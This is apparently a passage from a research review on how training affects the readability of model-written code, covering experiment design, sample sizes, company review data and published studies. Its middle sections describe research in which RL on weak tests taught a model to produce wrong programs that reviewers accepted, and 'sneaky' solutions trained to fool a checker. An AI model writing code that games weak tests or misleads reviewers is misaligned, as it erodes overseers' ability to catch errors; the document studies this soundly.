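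### Why reading time needs accuracy beside it

Review time is hard to interpret without a measure of accuracy, because a reviewer who finishes in two minutes may have understood a clear program or given up on a tangled one. Averaging only the times for correct answers can make a hard program look easier than it is, because perhaps only the most able readers answer correctly, and they may also be the fastest.

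Incentives can also affect how long participants take. In the experiment in *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025), some participants saw labels naming the algorithms in the code. The paper advises caution about its timing results because participants may have used all the available time to earn as many points as possible. Some said the labels helped them understand the code more quickly, but the recorded times would not show this if they then kept checking their answers.

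A time limit can hide a difference in how long two programs take to understand. If people need about 6 minutes for one program and 14 for another, nearly everyone will use all of a 5-minute limit on both, and the difference can only appear in accuracy. With a 20-minute limit, most people finish both, and the difference appears mainly in time. With a 10-minute limit, it appears partly in time and partly in accuracy. Researchers should then record unfinished attempts as "more than 10 minutes" and use a statistical method for cut-off times, because entering them as exactly 10 makes the harder program look easier than it is.

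Combining time and accuracy into one number does not remove the ambiguity. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) divided the time people spent looking for faults in code by the number of faults they found. Someone who finds four faults in two minutes gets the same score, 30 seconds per fault, as someone who finds one in 30 seconds and stops. A person who found nothing was scored by their total time, so giving up after 20 seconds would count as a better result than either. People in this experiment were both faster and more accurate in the easier conditions, so the combined measure probably did little harm. But it could hide the most important result if speed and accuracy move in opposite directions.

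Eye tracking shows in more detail how people spend their time. A *fixation* is a moment when the eye rests on one spot, and total fixation time on a passage measures how long someone looked at it. A *saccade* is the jump between two fixations. Short jumps suggest close reading, and long ones suggest skimming. These measures can show which lines slowed a reader down, but not whether the reader understood them.

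### How labels change a review

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they think a model wrote it. In the study, 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations each reviewed four Python files, which averaged 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. All of the code came from open-source projects as they stood before October 2021, so people had written it, although the researchers added some faults and poor style. In two of the four files, a comment marked one or two passages as the output of an invented AI tool, CodeForgeAI. The researchers rotated these labels so that some people read a passage with a label and others read the same passage without one.

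People looked at the labelled passages for longer. For a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, the label added about 5 seconds, or a third. For a more complex passage of 25 lines, it added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The label made little difference for very short passages. The length of the eye's jumps hardly changed, so the researchers concluded that people spent more time on the labelled code without reading it more closely. Of the 32 participants, 20 said they had applied the same standards to labelled and unlabelled code.

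The label also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some of the extra time may therefore have come from checking the code against the prompt, not from suspicion of AI. The researchers didn't measure how many faults people found, so it's unclear whether the extra time improved the reviews.

A label like this could produce a difference in reading time between two checkpoints even if their programs were identical. Every reader should therefore be told the same thing about where the programs came from. Hiding the checkpoint's name may not be enough, because reviewers who know a model's habits may recognise it from long documentation or repeated guards. Researchers can ask reviewers at the end to guess which checkpoint wrote each program. If the reviewers guess much better than chance, their opinions of the model could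 have affected the results.

### How familiarity changes a result

Oertel and colleagues studied how well people understand code they have written, alone or with a model. Their 35 participants included students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java method alone, wrote another with help from a chat model, and only read the description of a third. The participants didn't yet know that the study was about comprehension.

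The experimenters then inserted small faults, called *mutations*. They changed a number by one, reversed a condition, swapped an arithmetic operator or turned an "else if" into an "if". Participants looked for four mutations in each method they had produced and five in a ready-made solution to the third task.

| | Self-written | Written with a model | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutations found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
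| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Wrong marks, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Finds that people put down to memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | not reported |

The conditions differed mainly in how much each person had already worked on the code, so the results don't compare human-written code with model-written code. A language model had written two of the three ready-made solutions, so the unseen code was often model-written too. One participant said that human-written code was usually easier to understand and gave the unseen method as an example, but a model had written that method.

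Memory accounts for part of the gap. A person who remembers writing "less than" will notice that it now says "greater than", whether or not they understand the rest of the method. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that memory and comprehension both matter when a developer has to step in and fix something. But in a study of drift, prior knowledge would only add noise or bias, so nobody should review a program that they wrote, prompted a model for, or saw in an earlier session.

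The experiment also shows that self-assessment can reflect such differences poorly. Participants rated their understanding of their two methods before looking for mutations, and 18 of 33 gave both the same rating. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since people who rated their understanding one point higher needed about 20% less time per mutation.

### Designing a study of two checkpoints

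This design compares checkpoint A with a later checkpoint B, mainly by asking people to judge whether programs are correct. As in the calibration sample, the researchers take one passing program from each checkpoint for every matched task. They then make a faulty copy of each program, which gives four versions for each task.

Inserting the faults makes the comparison fairer than using programs that the models got wrong on their own. If training removes a model's obvious bugs, the remaining ones may be subtler, and reviewers would miss more of them even if the code were just as readable. The faults in A's and B's programs should be of the same kind and, where possible, in the same part of the algorithm. Each fault must make at least one test fail, because a change to code that never runs leaves the program correct. A separate sample of each checkpoint's real failures is still useful, because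 reviewers will face those bugs in practice.

Someone who has already reviewed A's solution to a task has an advantage when reading B's, so each person sees only one version. The researchers can divide reviewers into four groups and rotate the versions:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A, correct | B, correct | A, faulty | B, faulty |
| Group 2 | B, correct | A, faulty | B, faulty | A, correct |
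| Group 3 | A, faulty | B, faulty | A, correct | B, correct |
| Group 4 | B, faulty | A, correct | B, correct | A, faulty |

Every person reads equal numbers of programs from A and B, half of them faulty, and every version has readers. Each person should get the tasks in a random order, so that practice and tiredness affect both checkpoints equally. Researchers often skip such precautions. Wyrich and colleagues reviewed 95 comprehension experiments. In 69 of them, each person worked under every condition, but only 45 of these randomised or balanced the order of the tasks. In another 25, each person worked under only one condition, and only 6 of these balanced the groups for experience or skill.

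Reviewers shouldn't know how many programs are faulty, because they could use the number to guess. To prevent this, Oertel and colleagues inserted five mutations into the unseen code and four elsewhere, but that made the conditions slightly different. Rotating the versions avoids the problem as long as nobody tells reviewers that the split is even. Ideally, the person running the session also doesn't know which checkpoint wrote which program. Wyrich and colleagues also spread the conditions evenly over the day in their experiment with the invented understandability metric.

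The researchers should record each person's years of professional experience, skill in the language and experience of code review. Years alone are a poor guide to ability. In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, people who rated their coding skill a point higher took 37% less time per mutation, while each additional year of professional experience was associated with about 5% more time. A study of how drift affects code review also needs participants who review code. Just over half of the studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed used only students, and fewer than a tenth used only professionals.

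*Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments* (2023) lists programming experience, program length and the choice of comprehension measure as the threats to validity that researchers report most often. An experiment on variable names should keep program length constant. But training can make code harder to read partly by making it longer, so the main analysis here shouldn't adjust for length. A secondary analysis can adjust for it to see how much of the difference is explained by length.

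#### Analysing the judgements

Some people accept more programs than others, and some tasks are harder than others. A *mixed-effects model* allows for both by giving each person and each task its own adjustment. For judgements of correctness, a suitable model is

log-odds of accepting = a + b·later + c·faulty + d·(later × faulty) + person + task,

where "later" is 1 for programs from checkpoint B and 0 for A, and "faulty" is 1 for programs with a fault. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The coefficient b shows how much more willing reviewers are to accept B's correct programs, and b + d shows the same for faulty ones.

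A rise in the false positive rate from 30% to 40% makes b + d equal 0.44. If reviewers accept 80% of the correct programs from both checkpoints, b is 0 and d is 0.44, so reviewers have become worse at telling good programs from bad. If they accept 80% of A's correct programs and 86% of B's, b is about 0.43 and d is close to 0, which suggests they are more willing to accept any program from B.

The effect of the later checkpoint may also differ from task to task. The statistical model should allow for this variation, or it will understate the uncertainty about tasks outside the study. Khojah and colleagues similarly let the effect of the AI label vary between passages. For reading time, researchers can use the same kind of model with the logarithm of time as the outcome, as Oertel and colleagues did for time per mutation.

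### How many judgements a study needs

To detect a rise in the false positive rate from p₁ to p₂, each checkpoint needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

independent judgements. The figure 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For a rise from 30% to 40%,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353.

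Judgements by the same person aren't independent, because a lenient reviewer tends to accept many programs. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgements is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgements per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.05 = 1.45, so each checkpoint needs about 512 judgements, which takes 52 people for A and another 52 for B. Only faulty programs count towards the false positive rate, so if half the programs are faulty, each person would have to read 20 to make ten judgements that count.

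These figures assume that each person sees programs from only one checkpoint. If everyone reads equal numbers from both, as in the design above, a lenient reviewer raises both rates, and most of the effect of that leniency cancels when the rates are compared. The requirement then falls to roughly 353 × (1 − 0.05), or 335 judgements per checkpoint. If each person reads five faulty programs from each checkpoint, 67 people would be enough.

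Judgements of the same program are also correlated, because some faults are easier to spot than others. This can matter more than the differences between people. If the correlation is 0.2, then 20 faulty programs from each checkpoint provide at most as much information as 20 / 0.2 = 100 independent judgements, however many people read them, so a study with so few tasks could not reach 353. With 150 tasks, about four readers for each faulty program would be enough, which comes to 1,200 judgements of faulty programs across the two checkpoints, or 120 people judging ten each.

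Most comprehension experiments are much smaller. The studies that Wyrich and colleagues reviewed had between 5 and 277 participants, with a median of 34. An experiment in which 34 people each judged five faulty programs from each checkpoint would have about a 51% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40%, even if judgements of the same program were uncorrelated.

Changes in reading time may be easier to detect than changes in missed bugs. If the logarithm of reading time had a standard deviation of 0.5 after allowing for person and task, detecting a 20% increase would require about 118 independent readings per checkpoint. A study large enough to detect a slowdown could therefore be too small to detect a worrying increase in missed bugs, so researchers should choose the sample size for whichever outcome they care about most.

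### Review times in companies

Companies already record how long code review takes, and using those records would be far cheaper than running an experiment. Developers usually submit changes as *pull requests*, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the main codebase. The time between the first review and the final decision is a possible but uncertain measure of how hard the code was to understand.

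*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. After that, pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from first human review to completion and received about 9% more comments. These estimates compare pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjust for the number of lines and files changed.

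By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The recorded time includes hours when a pull request is waiting for someone to return to it, so it can rise because reviewers are busy, even if they spend no longer reading each one. Comparing pull requests from the same month controls for the general increase in workload, but not for differences in who reviews the AI-labelled ones or how urgently.

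The review process also affects the recorded time, so a shorter review doesn't necessarily mean the code was easier to understand. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) cites experiments from the late 1990s in which a more formal process lengthened reviews without finding more defects. Reviews took about a week in those experiments, about a day on the Linux and Apache projects, and less than a day at Microsoft.

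Larger changes take longer to review, and the median pull request in the study by He and colleagues grew from 35 lines to 61. The researchers adjusted for size, but a count of lines and files doesn't distinguish 60 lines of routine configuration from 60 lines of a new algorithm. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, so the labelled ones may have involved different kinds of work from the rest. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests had the label, so the comparison group was small and possibly unusual.

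Automated review makes the comparison harder still. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the study, the company began to approve some pull requests automatically, which shortened the measured delay for many of them. He and colleagues think their estimate of 20% is too low for this reason. But if automation mainly takes simple changes out of human review, the remaining changes are harder, and the average human review time could rise without any change in how the model writes.

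Overworked reviewers may also stop reading carefully. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without a comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but roughly doubled the number they approved without comment. He and colleagues didn't measure fatigue directly. If tired reviewers approve difficult code after a glance, the code they failed to understand will have short review times.

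The label may have caused some of the delay too. If reviewers at the company could see it, they may have spent longer on the code for the same reasons as the participants in the eye-tracking experiment, who read labelled human-written code more slowly. The developers who submitted the pull requests may also have taken longer to answer reviewers' questions, which counts as review time, if they understood their code less well because a model helped to write it.

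The company's records also can't show whether newer models write less readable code. Three major models came out during the study, but the data don't include which one each developer used. He and colleagues estimated the effect of each release on the number of pull requests, and an invented release date in August 2025 produced an effect as large as those of the real releases. Estimates for review times would have the same problem, because other things at the company were changing at the same time.

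The company reverted changes at about the same rate as before, and AI-labelled pull requests were merged at a similar rate to others. These results offer some reassurance about serious failures but little evidence about comprehension, since a team can keep code that works without understanding it. Maintainers' decisions about whether to merge model-written patches, covered in a later section, also depend on more than readability.

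A company could get much better evidence by randomly assigning each coding request to one of two checkpoints and hiding the assignment from both the developer and the reviewer. It would also need to measure active reading time as well as the time from first review to merge, and use the same automated approval rules for both checkpoints. A difference in review time would then be an effect of the checkpoint, but it might still come from longer patches or more bugs. A controlled study in which reviewers read correct and faulty versions of a random sample of the resulting programs would help show whether the code itself had become harder to understand.

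## What comparisons of one model before and after training show

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people review programs from the same model before and after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on reference solutions from APPS, a set of hard algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it on 2,165 problems with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The simplest tests were those the fine-tuned model's programs passed most often.

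The two tests stood in for human approval. In a pilot study, reviewers often judged programs by running them on simple inputs, averaging 2.4 tests per program. Passing the two simplest tests had a correlation of 0.59 with reviewers' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for passing every test and 0.63 between one reviewer's verdicts and another's. Wen and colleagues therefore call the training RLHF. But because the reward was based on so few tests, the experiment also bears on RLVR with weak tests.

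Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, judged programs from both checkpoints for a sample of 250 problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. They didn't know which checkpoint a program came from, and nobody judged two programs for the same problem.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that reviewers misjudged | 31.3% | 45.7% |
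| False positive rate, on problems that both checkpoints failed | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Average time per program | 540 s | 558 s |

Reviewers also approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after training, although the share of correct programs barely changed.

These figures are enough to work out where the extra approvals went. Let A be the share of programs that reviewers approved, E the share they misjudged, and C the share that were correct. Then

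share that were wrong but approved = (A + E − C) / 2.

After training, the share of programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 points, and the share they judged wrongly rose by 14.4. If the share of correct programs stayed the same, the share that were wrong but approved rose by about 14 points, and the share that were correct and approved hardly changed. The reviewers had therefore become worse at telling correct programs from incorrect ones, not just more lenient.

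Among incorrect programs, those from the trained model also had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. For one problem, the starting model put the main test in a helper function called "check", where reviewers easily found the mistake. The trained model used no helpers and wrote nested loops and "if" statements instead. Its program passed all the tests that reviewers wrote, and they accepted it. It passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's rejected program passed 58.3%.

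### Unreadable code or well-hidden bugs

Wen and colleagues suggest that reviewers couldn't follow the trained model's programs, so they relied on running tests, which the model had learned to pass. But the model's learning to pass tests could explain the rise in false positives even if its code became no harder to read. A reviewer who never reads the code might accept any program that works on two or three easy inputs. If 30% of wrong programs pass those inputs before training and 48% pass them afterwards, this reviewer's false positive rate rises as much as it did in the experiment, even if the code is just as readable.

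Some of the evidence fits this simpler account. Reviewers in the pilot relied on simple tests before the researchers designed the reward. In the main study, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests.

The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk can give change to everyone in a queue. The starting model's program looked up the banknotes of the two previous customers without checking that there were two, and reviewers noticed this from the code alone. The trained model's program checked the customer's position in the queue first. It was still wrong, but it passed all five tests that reviewers wrote. The extra check resembles the defensive style described at the start, but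 a few examples can't show whether such checks became more common.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could take the trained model's wrong programs and reorganise half of them into helper functions without fixing the bugs. If reviewers accepted fewer of the reorganised programs, poor structure would be part of the cause. Reorganising a program would not change which tests it passes, so a reviewer who relied only on tests would accept both groups equally often.

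The structural results come from incorrect programs, so they don't show whether correct programs changed in the same way. If the starting model often left out a difficult case and the trained model attempted it, complexity would rise without any change in style. Merging helper functions also raises the average complexity per function, so the two structural changes may partly be one change.

Wen and colleagues chose a suitable starting point. They compared the model after SFT with the same model after reinforcement learning, so SFT can't explain the difference. Their results don't show how a base model differs from a finished one.

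The small change in reviewing time is weak evidence that the code took no longer to understand. Reviewers used 90% of the ten-minute limit on code the model wrote before training and 93% on code it wrote afterwards, so there was little room for an increase. The similar times do suggest that reviewers hadn't stopped trying.

The study had only ten reviewers. The error rate rose for nine of them, but a paired test across reviewers gave a p-value of 0.049, just below the usual threshold. The researchers drew 200 of the 250 problems in equal numbers from those both checkpoints got right and those both got wrong, so the false positive rates are probably based on about 100 problems. If reviewers judged each program once and independently, the 95% interval for the 18.3-point rise would run from about 5 to 32 points. Allowing for differences between reviewers would widen the interval, and it wouldn't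 cover variation between training runs.

The confidence ratings are harder to interpret. After training, reviewers more often said they were 75% confident that a wrong program was correct. But the researchers paid $9 for a correct verdict at full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for "unsure". A reviewer who was guessing could therefore expect to earn $5 by claiming full confidence but only $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues warn against treating these ratings as probabilities.

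### The run with a full test suite

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues describe a control run that rewarded the model only when a program passed all of a problem's tests. Reviewers judged programs for 160 of the 250 problems. More of the programs were correct than before training, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the two-test reward. Reviewers also became more confident, and their confidence matched their accuracy more closely.

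This result suggests that much of the harm in the main experiment came from the weak tests and not from reinforcement learning itself. Developers using RLVR try to reward programs that are correct on every input, but the more bugs their tests miss, the more their training resembles the main experiment rather than the control.

The control run doesn't show whether thorough tests protect readability. Reviewers may have done better because the programs had fewer bugs that simple tests miss, even if the code was just as tangled. Wen and colleagues report how people judged these programs, but give the helper-function and complexity results only for the two-test run. Taking the same two measurements on the control run's programs, using only problems that both checkpoints solved, would test readability drift much better than the published comparison does.

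### A dispute about the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that it cut off both inputs and outputs. Their main criticism concerns a separate experiment in which a model answered questions about long stories. The training code shortened the stories so much that, by GPT-4o's estimate, more than 86% no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward model didn't receive the story, so it could only reward answers for being plausible, whether or not they were correct.

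They reran one version of this experiment with full stories, a newer model that could handle their length, and a prompt that asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was little better than chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study.

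The programming experiment had a milder form of the same problem. The training code cut off problem descriptions after 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% to 35% of them. It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have taught the model to write denser code.

The token limit could explain the missing helper functions. A program that exceeds the limit is cut off and gets no reward, and each helper function uses tokens for its definition and calls. The limit explains the higher complexity less well, because extra branches use tokens too. *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, offers another explanation for the complexity. A model that sees only part of a problem may add branches to cover cases that the missing text might mention.

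Chandna and colleagues write there that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws accounted for most of the effect on programming. They didn't retrain the coding model, so nobody knows how much of the effect would remain. If the run with a full test suite had the same limits, the limits alone can't explain why reviewers were misled so much more after the two-test run. The limits could still explain part of the change in structure.

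In a reply published with the LessWrong version, the original researchers defend the set-up as realistic. They say popular training tools commonly shorten inputs and many companies can't afford to train on long texts. They also say they withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. These points may justify the question-answering experiment as a model of careless or cheap supervision. A 384-token limit is a more serious problem for readability drift, because it directly rewards one way of laying out a program.

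Chandna and colleagues also tested the published checkpoint from before reinforcement learning and found that it solved about 35% of the programming problems, similar to the original figure. Since training barely changed this share, a reviewer who rejected every program would have been wrong about 35% of the time. The actual reviewers, after ten minutes of work, were wrong 45.7% of the time on the trained model's programs, so they would have been more accurate if they had rejected every program.

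### Human accuracy over several rounds of training

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could check a model's work as training went on. The models wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, so the study is a useful guide to measurement but isn't direct evidence about code.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and had first been lightly fine-tuned on mathematics that included human-written proofs. In one run, reinforcement learning rewarded only a correct final answer. The model became accurate, but its solutions no longer resembled human ones, and people working under a time limit found them hard to evaluate.

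A second kind of training also rewarded solutions that a smaller model could recognise as correct. Over successive rounds, people became more accurate at judging these solutions. This model solved more problems than it had at the start, but fewer than the model trained only on answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this shortfall a "legibility tax".

The researchers also trained the model to write wrong solutions that would convince the smaller model. People became less accurate at judging these "sneaky" solutions in later rounds. If people had only become more willing to accept solutions, that could explain both this drop and their higher accuracy on the solutions trained to be checkable. The higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that people understood the checkable solutions better. The sneaky solutions are also a worst case, because the model had learned to make them deceptive.

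Researchers could apply the same schedule to code, using the review task from the previous section. They would take programs from several checkpoints and plot the share of correct programs and the share of incorrect programs that reviewers accept at each checkpoint.

The answer-only run and Wen and colleagues' full-test run both used an accurate reward, but solutions became harder to check in the first, while reviewers coped well in the second. One possible reason is that tests run the program people read, whereas a mathematics grader checks only the final answer. A muddled step in a written solution doesn't lower the reward if the answer is right, but a muddled line of code may well make a test fail. Results from the story questions fit this explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only the correct choice, the model's supporting arguments were generally unconvincing, and reviewers tended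 to answer "unsure".

If this is right, thorough tests partly protect against confused logic. They would still have no effect on names, comments and redundant checks, which in that respect are like the working in a mathematics solution.

### Preference training from two starting points

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, scored readability before and after training on preferences. They used two methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a chosen answer c and a rejected answer r to the same prompt, and in its standard form it minimises

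−ln σ(β · [ln(π(c)/π₀(c)) − ln(π(r)/π₀(r))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ the model it started from, β a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. BoNBoN trains on the best of several answers and contrasts it with the worst. Both methods learn from a fixed set of answers and don't reward new ones, so neither is reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

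Sivapiran and Uddin trained five models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each from two starting points, the pretrained base model and the developer's instruction-tuned version. They fine-tuned each version on the chosen answers (SFT), then applied DPO or BoNBoN. GPT-3.5 rated readability out of 10 on 100 problems.

| Model | Starting point | Before | After SFT | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
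| Llama-3-8B | Pretrained | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 6.03 | 4.52 | 6.45 | 6.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Pretrained | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 8.35 | 8.27 | 8.22 | 8.13 |
| CodeLlama-7B | Pretrained | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Pretrained | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 4.48 | 4.04 | 4.15 | 4.14 |
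| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | Pretrained | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.37 | 1.51 |
| | Instruction-tuned | 7.04 | 7.14 | 7.12 | 7.14 |

Most of the pretrained scores are too low to be informative. Llama-3's average of 0.04 means that it received a total of four points for 100 answers. It is more likely that the model failed to respond to the requests, as base models often do, than that nearly all its code was completely unreadable. The low scores also make the percentage changes misleading. CodeLlama's readability score rose by 82% from its pretrained score, but that was an increase of 0.41 on a ten-point scale.

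The instruction-tuned models give a clearer comparison, except for CodeLlama, which scored below 1 throughout. Between the start and end of training, DPO lowered the readability score for three of the five models and raised it for two, with an average change of −0.02. BoNBoN also lowered the score for three models and raised it for two. These scores show no consistent effect on readability.

For Llama-3, the measured change depends heavily on the starting point. Its score fell by 1.51 points during SFT, then rose by 1.93 during DPO. The final model therefore scored 0.42 points higher than the original instruction-tuned model, a much smaller gain than a comparison with the SFT model would show.

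The judge is another source of uncertainty. Sivapiran and Uddin compared GPT-3.5 with a human annotator on 200 problems. Their ratings were within three points of each other 85% of the time, and chance-corrected agreement at that tolerance was 0.64. With a tolerance of one point, it fell to 0.38. Averaging over 100 problems helps, but not enough to detect small changes reliably. If ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two independent averages would have a standard error of 0.28, which is larger than most of the DPO and BoNBoN changes for the instruction-tuned models other than Llama-3. The averages also include answers that don't work, so they aren't a matched comparison.

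The training had a different aim from rewards for passing tests, which might make code harder to read. The readability scores appear to come from models trained on pairs of answers generated with prompts about code quality, including readability. Sivapiran and Uddin also built pairs for correctness, in which the chosen answer passed its tests and the rejected one failed. Rating the readability of code from models trained only on those pairs would better test whether training makes code harder to read, because any change would be a side effect.

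### What coding runs record

Research teams that train coding models already save intermediate checkpoints and measure many kinds of behaviour. In a training run on MiMo-V2.5, for example, Ye and colleagues recorded a rise in the pass rate on held-out tasks from 35.0% to 44.7% and considerable changes in how the model worked.

| Behaviour during training | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Files read and searches made before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
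| Share of written code that had already appeared in the model's reasoning | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Different checks run after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

The average attempt grew from 37.3 to 50.1 turns on SWE-bench Pro, where models fix bugs in existing projects, but shrank from 155.1 to 122.8 turns on ProgramBench, where they write whole programs. Attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task from the same checkpoint.

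None of these measures describes how readable the finished code is, and the changes they record could make it easier or harder to read. A model that reads more of a project might reuse its existing functions and follow its naming conventions, which would help readers, but one that runs more checks might find more edge cases and add a guard for each, which would give readers more code to follow. The growing overlap between reasoning and code shows that the model drafts more before it writes, but not whether the drafts are simple.

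The reward in this run was designed not to depend on how a program was structured. A program had to pass hidden tests of its behaviour, and an agent reviewed those tests to remove requirements about internal structure that the task description didn't support. This makes sense for judging correctness, since many different designs can work.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter reward that also has no term for readability. A formal verifier checks for a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input. The model earns partial credit for each part of the proof that succeeds and a bonus of 2 when the whole program is verified, and it loses points for changing the specification or assuming what it should prove. After training, the model completed 93.5% of held-out code-generation tasks with a valid proof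 on DafnyBench, a set of programs with formal specifications, up from 66.1% before.

Verified programs would suit a readability study because they avoid the main difficulty in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. If programs from both checkpoints provably meet the same specification, hidden bugs in one set can't explain why people take longer to read it. But researchers would have to count the proof annotations separately from the working code. These annotations specify for the verifier what stays true during a loop, and they might help readers or just give them more to read.

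A team with an archive like that of Ye and colleagues could check whether code drifts under ordinary test rewards without training another model. Their test schedule works out to 600 attempts per checkpoint. At the reported pass rates, about 210 attempts succeeded at the first checkpoint and 268 at the last. The tasks are also large enough for code structure to matter. In the training set, the median reference solution adds or deletes 142 lines, and about two-thirds of the solutions change at least two files. The team could compute decision points, function lengths and comment counts for the successful attempts in an afternoon, then give reviewers a sample of matched pairs.

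## Comparing released models and what that can add

Few outsiders can get the checkpoints from a company's training run, so most researchers compare the models that companies release. Two released models are likely to differ in their training data, size, fine-tuning examples and rewards. They may also run with different built-in instructions and tools, which each company chooses for its product. In simplified form,

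difference between two models = effects of data + size + fine-tuning + rewards + prompts and tools,

and a comparison measures only the total. As with base and finished models, opposite effects can cancel out, so a new model's code may look simpler than its predecessor's even if test rewards made it more complex.

Changing the prompt can affect a model's score as much as switching to another company's model. Orlanski and colleagues tested coding agents with a plain prompt and with one that listed wasteful patterns to avoid. The second prompt cut GPT 5.5's erosion index from 0.49 to 0.21 without any change to its weights. The gap between GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 with the plain prompt was about as large (0.49 against 0.76). Each model ran in its own developer's command-line tool, so part of that gap may come from the tools.

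### Correct programs from ten companies and laboratories

Huang and colleagues, at universities in Australia and the United States and with some funding from Oracle Labs, scored 65,663 Python programs written by 73 models. Each program was a model's first attempt at a problem from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming tasks. The table covers the most accurate model from each of ten organisations and includes only programs that passed the tests on hard problems.

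| Model | Source lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Comment lines | Maintainability index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Thinking) | 27.3 | 7.10 | 6.41 | 76.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 32.3 | 7.23 | 1.31 | 52.2 |
| Grok-3-Mini (High) | 45.9 | 10.55 | 9.96 | 65.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 38.7 | 12.94 | 17.30 | 66.7 |
| o3 (High) | 35.9 | 13.45 | 11.68 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.1 | 14.50 | 3.87 | 54.8 |
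| Kimi-k1.6 | 42.1 | 14.56 | 2.63 | 55.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 42.1 | 15.50 | 0.03 | 40.7 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 43.6 | 16.74 | 0.02 | 40.1 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 46.7 | 18.06 | 0.00 | 39.7 |

All of these programs passed their tests, but the models' average number of comment lines ranges from 0 to 17. The three models that wrote almost no comments also have the three lowest maintainability scores, largely because the index includes a term for comments. Comments account for roughly 20 of the 35 points between Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 when Radon's formula is applied to the average figures.

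The complexity figures need more caution. These models solved nearly all the easy problems, so on those problems the averages for all programs and for correct programs should be almost equal. The average lengths are almost equal, but Claude Opus 4's average complexity is 8.16 for all programs and 3.54 for correct ones. DeepSeek-R1's averages are much closer, at 6.50 and 6.10.

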